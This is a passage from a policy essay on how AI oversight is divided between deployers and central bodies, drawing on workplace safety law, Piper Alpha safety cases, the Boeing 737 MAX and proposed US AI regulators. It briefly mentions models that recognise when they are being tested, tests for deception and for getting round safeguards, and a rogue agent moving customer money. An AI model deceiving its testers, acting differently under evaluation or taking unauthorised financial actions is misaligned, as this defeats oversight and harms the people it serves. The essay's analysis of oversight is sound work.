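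The Burns case also shows that others besides companies can bend an agency to their purposes. The executive order gives officials a role in choosing which organisations get early access to powerful models. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research body, warns that a government could use such a role against companies it is in conflict with. Shortly before Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected organisations, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology.

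Secrecy makes either kind of influence harder to detect. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration completed the framework for its voluntary tests by early August but had not published it in September. Neither the government nor a developer has to release the results, or even disclose that a test took place. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers and let developers train their models for it, but that does not justify withholding the names of the models the government has tested.

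Defenders of central oversight can point out that deployers depend on developers too. Kuehnert and colleagues found that public agencies relied on forms that vendors had filled in as marketing. An agency with its own testers is better placed, even if it is short of computers. The UK institute has also published unfavourable findings about models from companies it relies on for access, which suggests that dependence does not always keep a tester from reporting problems.

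### Mistakes that reach everyone

A hospital that wrongly rejects a useful tool affects its own patients. When the US restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, foreign users lost access regardless of what they used the models for. Even a foreign hospital that had carefully validated Fable 5 on its own records would have lost access until the restriction ended.

A body can also approve a model too easily, and thousands of deployers may then skip tests of their own. A second tester reduces this danger. If two testers each miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If they use the same methods, the figure will be closer to 20% because their mistakes will overlap, just as ten forecasting agents running on one model were worth little more than one. Keeping new models from British testers until the Americans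 have finished may delay the second opinion until after the model's release.

A central body can publish what it finds and let each deployer decide what to do, instead of making decisions that bind everyone. This works for hospitals choosing a triage aid, but it does not protect people whom an attacker might harm with the same model, because publishing the danger does not stop the attacker from using it.

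### Which weaknesses more power would cure

A general body with a legal right to examine every model on sale in its country, and as many good engineers as the developers have, would not depend on companies for access or for test results. That dependence comes from a lack of power and staff, and it accounts for most of the difference on paper between the UK institute and the European Commission. The body would still have no authority over models that existed only abroad. More engineers would also help it revise its tests faster, but they would not speed up the passage of laws.

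Better staff would help a general body only a little with models that recognise tests, because the difficulty comes from testing itself and affects Anthropic's own researchers as much as any government's. More engineers would also not give the body knowledge of a particular ward or personnel department, which it lacks because it is central. It could lower its threshold to include every small hiring model, but it would still need employers to supply the cases, as the sepsis researchers needed data from each hospital.

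A general body's mistakes also spread because it is central, and more power makes the spread worse. More power raises the risk of capture too, because companies and politicians gain more by influencing a body that can block a product than one that can only publish a report. The US government's power let it cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 in June. The UK institute could not have made that mistake, nor could it have held back a model that really was too dangerous to release.

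## How operator knowledge and central oversight are combined

Governments had to divide responsibility for dangerous work long before AI. The manager of a factory or an oil platform knows more about its risks than any inspector, but may have little reason to act on that knowledge. Firms in several industries have therefore had to analyse their own risks and have outsiders check the analysis. Some of these arrangements have run for decades.

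### Duties on those who create the risk

In 1970, when about 1,000 people were dying at work every year, the British government appointed a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the law on safety at work. The most fundamental conclusion of its 1972 report was that Britain needed "a more effectively self-regulating system", because outside agencies could achieve only a limited amount by enforcing detailed rules (Payne, 2018, *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, a lawyer's letter enclosing the report). The primary responsibility would lie with "those who create the risks and those who work with them" (Hansard, *Safety and Health at Work*, a parliamentary debate).

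The committee did not assume that employers understood their risks well. It considered apathy the most important reason for accidents, because serious accidents are rare in any one person's experience. In the 1960s, about 4.5 in every 100,000 factory workers died in accidents each year. At that rate, a factory with 200 workers would average about one death every 110 years, so a manager could run a dangerous machine for a whole career without it killing anyone.

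The committee therefore also wanted a stronger central institution. According to the minister's summary in Hansard (1972), its proposals included a single framework of law and a national Safety and Health Authority to replace several separate bodies. The Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974 and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in 1975. Robens thus accepted the duty claim but not the sufficiency claim, and HSE took on roughly the role in workplace safety that a general governing body would have for AI.

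The Robens committee wanted to reserve prosecution for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences, because prosecutions were slow, took up inspectors' time and ended in fines too small to matter to a large firm. For other offences, it preferred notices that inspectors could issue themselves. An improvement notice orders a firm to correct a fault by a certain date, and a prohibition notice stops the work.

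History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* notes that admirers regard the Robens changes as transformational, while critics have called the philosophy behind them naive and misconceived. For AI, the role of "those who work with them" may be the harder part to copy. A machine operator at risk of injury can complain to a union or a safety representative, but a rejected job applicant has neither inside the company whose software made the decision.

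### A case that the regulator must accept

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry criticised both the operator and the Department of Energy's safety inspectorate (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990), and the government moved responsibility for offshore safety to HSE.

Cullen's central recommendation was the safety case, a document in which the operator of each installation shows that it has adequate systems for managing safety and has reduced the risks from major accidents as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE examines the case and decides whether to accept it. Operating without an accepted case is an offence.

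The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) shows what the review added. By March 1995 the assessors had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before their safety cases could be accepted and 575 that might prevent acceptance. In a limited sample, nearly 45% of issues concerned engineering, 40% the analysis of hazards, and the rest management. Operators responded by installing new equipment, looking for hazards more rigorously and improving the fire protection of escape routes. The assessors thought the review's indirect effect might be at least as great, because an operator that expects questions does the analysis more carefully.

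The evaluation also estimated the effect on risk at 13 installations. The operators' figures implied a total of four deaths a year before the planned improvements and 1.19 afterwards, a fall of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and the other ten installations together accounted for only about half a death a year. These figures are calculated risks rather than counted deaths, and the operators had other reasons to improve after Piper Alpha. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management.

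The regulations cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Managers complained about the paperwork, which smaller companies found especially heavy. Many companies lacked the expertise for the numerical risk analysis and hired contractors to do it, so outsiders did part of the analysis that was meant to be local. More than a fifth of the workers surveyed believed that HSE wrote the safety cases.

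### When to regulate the planning

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), gave this family of rules its name. A regulator can prescribe a method, such as a particular guard on a machine. It can set a required result, such as a limit on emissions. Or it can require firms to analyse their own hazards and plan how to control them. Which works best depends on how much firms differ and how easily the regulator can measure results:

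| | Firms are much alike | Firms differ a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to measure | Prescribe the method or the result | Prescribe the result |
| Results are hard to measure | Prescribe the method | Require each firm to analyse and plan |

Epic's sepsis tool shows how this applies to AI. Prescribing a method, such as an alarm at a score of 37, would have suited Emory but not Michigan. A regulator could instead prescribe a result, such as catching 60% of cases, and a large hospital could check whether it met the target. A hospital with 25 beds would need more than two years to find out. For that hospital, and for software that drafts clinical notes, a duty to analyse and plan, preferably with outside help, is the most practical of the three approaches.

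In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear tested whether requiring companies to plan does more than produce plans. During the 1990s, 14 American states required manufacturing plants to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals, but most did not require them to carry out the plans. Bennear compared about 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws and found that the laws reduced toxic releases by nearly 30%. The effect had disappeared about six years after a state adopted its law.

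The plants reported their own releases, and states that pass such laws may differ in other ways from states that don't, though Bennear's comparison allowed for some of this. The fading could mean that plants ran out of cheap improvements or that planning had become routine. Either way, a hospital's first assessment of its AI tools may achieve more than its seventh, unless someone outside the hospital keeps asking new questions.

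### Delegating the check to the firm

The Boeing 737 MAX is the standard example of the danger of letting a firm do its own outside review. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

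The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long authorised Boeing employees to check compliance on its behalf. This made sense because the FAA could not examine every part of an aircraft and Boeing's engineers knew it best. But the engineers worked for Boeing, whose schedule depended on their answers. In its final report of September 2020, the transport committee of the US House of Representatives found that the arrangement created conflicts of interest and that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the employees who did this work reported undue pressure.

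Delegation does not explain why the FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. The agency's own analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the software. The FAA told pilots how to respond to a malfunction while Boeing worked on a correction. It had the incident data and the power to ground the fleet, but did not ground it until after the second crash.

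Four elements recur in these cases: analysis by the firm, review by somebody the firm does not control, a place where incidents from many firms come together, and the power to stop. New York's law on hiring tools has a weak version of two and lacks the others:

| | Offshore safety cases | Boeing 737 MAX | New York's Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local analysis | The operator analyses its own installation | Boeing analysed MCAS | An audit of race and sex bias |
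| Outside review | HSE examines every case | Boeing employees did much of it for the FAA | An auditor whom the employer pays |
| Shared evidence | HSE sees all the cases and takes common problems to industry bodies | The FAA had data from the first crash | No register of audits |
| Power to stop | No accepted case, no operation | The FAA had it and delayed | No pass mark |

The operator of an oil platform can inspect the pipes and replace them. A hospital using an AI triage aid can write a safety case about its own procedures, alarms and staff, but it has to rely on the developer for the model inside the tool. A safety case for AI would therefore need at least two authors, and the hospital's part would be less reliable if the developer could change the model without telling anyone.

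### How countries have divided the work

The UK began with the approach closest to deployers. The government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. It proposed no new regulator and initially no new legal duty. A central government team would watch for risks that crossed sectors. The appeal was that a medicines regulator would judge medical AI and a financial regulator would judge AI used in lending.

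By 2026 the weakness of this plan was clear enough that the government itself wanted to legislate on incident reports. No existing regulator was responsible for a model that serves all their sectors, and the AI Security Institute had no powers over developers. Critics who want binding duties on developers do not propose taking medical AI away from the medicines regulator, so the British dispute is mostly about what oversight to add above the sector regulators.

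The White House's *National Policy Framework*, published in March 2026, recommends that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and rely instead on existing regulators with subject expertise and on industry-led standards. It also recommends overriding state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and barring states from regulating AI development. States could still enforce general laws that prohibit fraud or protect children, and could regulate their own use of AI.

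The framework would also stop states from penalising developers for unlawful acts that other people commit with their models. The person who misused the model, or the organisation that deployed it, would be responsible for the harm under state law. The rule is justified in that developers cannot control every customer, but it would weaken one of the few incentives they have to make misuse harder. Laufer and colleagues showed that rules binding only downstream companies can lead a developer to invest less in safety.

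Relying on sector regulators works only if they cover the AI in their sectors. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, points out that SR 26-2, the American guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models, excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks therefore have this kind of guidance for older statistical models but not for the newer systems, which they understand least.

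It is unsettled who should answer for a rogue AI agent that moves money out of a customer's account. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that Senator Ruben Gallego put this question to Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, at a Senate hearing in November. She declined to take a position and promised to coordinate with bank regulators within the "existing legal framework". Some banks already hold the customer responsible for having let the agent in. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House in September that the companies creating AI should be liable for it.

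Ireland has to apply the EU's AI Act, which gives the European Commission authority over general-purpose models. Ireland chose to divide oversight of AI uses among existing regulators. In September 2025 it named 15 bodies as competent authorities, including the central bank, the data protection commission and the medicines regulator, and planned a national AI office to coordinate them. A hospital would mostly deal with a regulator that already knows hospitals. Without the coordinating office, 15 bodies could each see one case of the same fault and not recognize that it was shared.

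South Africa also intended to distribute oversight among existing institutions, but with no body like the Commission above them. It withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. Its general laws still apply to companies that use AI, but no public institution there has a specific duty to examine general-purpose models.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of jurisdictions without a frontier developer, such as Brazil, India, Kenya and the UK. They included the EU but excluded the United States and China. Between June and July they collected 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risk, testing and verification, prohibitions, and reporting serious incidents. South Africa had no provisions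 in any of the four.

Only three of the provisions on assessing systemic risk apply to deployers. Public authorities are responsible for 46% of the provisions, and developers and other providers for nearly as many. These figures don't show that lawmakers rejected the duty claim, because Schwab and colleagues counted a provision in this area only if it concerned risk to a whole system, sector or society, above the level of any single deployment. A rule that a hospital must analyse its own triage aid would not qualify.

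Deployers appear much more often in the provisions on testing and verification, where 43 apply to them and 40 to providers. Together, the figures show that governments ask deployers to check their tools and ask others to consider society-wide risk. This division is reasonable, given what each can see.

Ninety of the 136 testing provisions rely on self-assessment, while 30 allow for an independent third party. Only six are in binding law. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on systemic risk require anyone to send the assessment to a named authority. When organisations keep their assessments to themselves, regulators cannot use them to see that many organisations have found the same problem.

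Many of the central bodies also cannot act on what they learn. Schwab and colleagues classed nine institutions as dedicated AI regulators, and five of them have no enforcement powers. Among the jurisdictions with a body that evaluates models, only the EU lets that body act on its findings. Ten of the twenty have no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents, and outside the EU, no provider has a binding duty to do so.

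Many existing reporting duties use channels from older fields. South Korea has a general AI law, but its duty to report AI incidents is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. The advantage is that the regulator already knows those companies. Rules on the resilience of financial firms can also require them to group incidents and look for a common cause, a requirement Schwab and colleagues found in none of the AI provisions. The disadvantage is that an AI fault with no data breach, service failure or suspicious payment may not trigger a report.

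Counting provisions is a limited measure because strategy documents and statutes both add to the total, and the researchers did not observe what companies do. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so a voluntary rule in Japan may have more effect than a binding one elsewhere. The researchers also chose the sample themselves, and it does not represent all countries.

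### Proposals for a new American regulator

Four proposals from 2026 would add the oversight across sectors that the United States lacks. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), the law professor Cass Sunstein proposes a public agency, probably with five members. It could investigate companies, require regular reports, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts would review at least its rules and penalties. Sunstein leaves open whether the agency should license models and whether AI companies should fund it.

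Sunstein would like the commission to be independent of the President, but doubts that the Supreme Court would now allow it. The President might instead publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause, but no court could enforce that promise, so the commission would be exposed to the political pressure that pushed Collin Burns out of the government's testing centre after four days.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prefers a body closer to the industry. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). As Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes it, the AI version would work like this:

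1. The body sets benchmarks, and a model that scores above a threshold counts as a frontier model.
2. The developer voluntarily submits the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests it for dangerous abilities, deception and attempts to get round safeguards, working with government laboratories where national security is involved.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

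Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Because the threshold depends on benchmarks, the body could update it without waiting for Congress. Models below the frontier would be exempt, so the hiring filter built on a small model would again not be covered.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the body running "before year-end". Within days, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering something similar. The idea had not become law by early December. Meta head Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

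FINRA has a mixed record. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports a former enforcement chief's complaint that its fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay them than comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, though one consultancy counted at least 13 that deserved it. The consultancy advises lawyers who sue brokers, so it has an interest in the matter. Kahn also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who accepts voluntary tests at first only if there is a clear plan to make them mandatory, and wants independent auditors to check the companies.

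Ramzanali and Lenhart make a more basic objection. FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress passed, and the SEC approves its work. An AI body would have no comparable set of laws to enforce and no experienced agency overseeing it. They want Congress to create a new expert agency that would also deal with competition and data protection.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes a regulatory body designed to meet such objections. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. A government supervisor would approve every rule, and could write its own if the body failed to produce an adequate one by a deadline. A levy on the companies that sell computing power would pay for the staff, so no single developer could threaten the budget. Thomas also wants the tests to cover models that a company uses only internally, which would have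 included OpenAI's prototype.

Thomas also gives deployers a duty. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may be abroad and beyond the reach of American law. The organisation that deploys the model would therefore have to show that it meets the rules and declare that it has not weakened the safeguards. The supervisor would test models at public expense and keep a register of those it approved, so that companies would not all have to repeat the same test. This is a sensible use of central testing, because a clinic could check the register and spend its effort on its patients.

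The Cato Institute prefers several private evaluators to one. An evaluator specialising in hacking might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one specialising in biological risks to the health department. The government's testing centre, CAISI, would set the threshold for frontier models and a common minimum standard for the tests. Competition might improve the methods, and one evaluator's mistake would not affect every field, but Cato concedes that developers might shop around for the most lenient evaluator. CAISI would also be the only natural body to handle general weaknesses in models, such as a tendency to deceive.

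Cato's argument rests partly on FINRA's history. In 1934, Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves while the SEC held its powers in reserve. It expanded the SEC's authority in 1975 because of gaps in how the exchanges performed. American courts also limit how far a private body can use coercive power without a public agency reviewing its decisions. A private body that can keep a model off the market will therefore need close supervision, which takes away some of the speed that made it attractive.

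| | Sunstein | Hassabis | Thomas | Cato Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | A public commission | One body, mostly funded by industry | One industry body; a public supervisor approves the rules | Several private evaluators under sector agencies |
| Who can stop a model | The commission, at least in an emergency | The body, once its tests become mandatory | The body before release, the supervisor afterwards | A federal agency |
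| Duties on deployers | None specified | None specified | Testing and declarations for open-weight models | None specified |

All four proposals are mainly about developers. None explains where a hospital would send a report about an error in one of its own tools, although that report may be the first evidence of a fault in the model.

### Following one fault

Suppose a hospital uses a triage aid that a software company built on a general-purpose model. Nurses notice that it gave low urgency to three women who were having heart attacks. All three had described nausea and tiredness and apologised for making a fuss. The hospital checks a year of records and finds the same pattern.

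The hospital can protect its own patients that day by switching the tool off or having a nurse review every low rating. But it cannot tell whether the nurses have been entering notes in a way that loses information, the software company wrote poor instructions for the model, or the model itself discounts people who speak hesitantly.

| Where the fault lies | Who can confirm it | Who can correct it | Who else is at risk |
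|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's procedures | The hospital | The hospital | Hospitals with the same procedures |
| The software company's instructions | The software company, by replaying the cases | The software company | Its other customers |
| The model | The developer or an outside tester | The developer; the software company can add a workaround | Everyone who uses the model, inside and outside medicine |

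Who the hospital must tell depends on the country. In the EU, once the AI Act's duties on deployers begin, it will have to tell the provider and the authorities, even if nobody has been hurt. If the tool is also a medical device, most incident reports fall under medical device law instead.

In the United States, hospitals must tell the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer within ten working days about any death that a medical device may have caused. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. But American law does not treat all software that advises clinicians as a medical device, and a hospital that finds a fault in a silent trial, before it harms anyone, has no general duty to report it. People outside the hospital may therefore never learn of the fault.

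The provider in this case is the software company. It knows its customers and can warn them, though a warning may reduce its sales and lead to lawsuits. If it traces the fault to the model, its contract and goodwill largely determine whether it tells the developer. The developer can test the model directly and knows which companies build on it, but not necessarily which hospitals use their products. It may also hesitate to change the model, because a change that improves triage could make the model worse at something else.

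The EU's reporting duty on developers sets no fixed deadline, as Schwab and colleagues note, so it is hard to prove that a report was late. The duty also does little good if the developer never hears from the hospital.

A fault is also easier to detect when all reports go to one register. Suppose 400 hospitals across the EU use the triage aid, and the fault causes one missed heart attack in each hospital every two years. If hospitals recognise and report one in ten of these 200 annual cases, there will be 20 reports a year. A single register would receive about five in the first three months, all describing the same kind of patient. If the reports went to 27 national registers that did not share them, each would receive fewer than one a year on average, and none would have a pattern to investigate.

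A medicines regulator with a good register could find this fault and make the software company correct it. But it would have no reason to contact a bank that uses the same model to sort customers' complaints, where the model might also give hesitant or apologetic customers a low priority. A body that receives reports from both fields, or can test the model after seeing one report, would have to make that connection. In the EU that could be the AI Office, which can also order the developer to restrict the model. In the United States it could be CAISI, but hospitals have no duty to report to it and it cannot order a developer to change anything.
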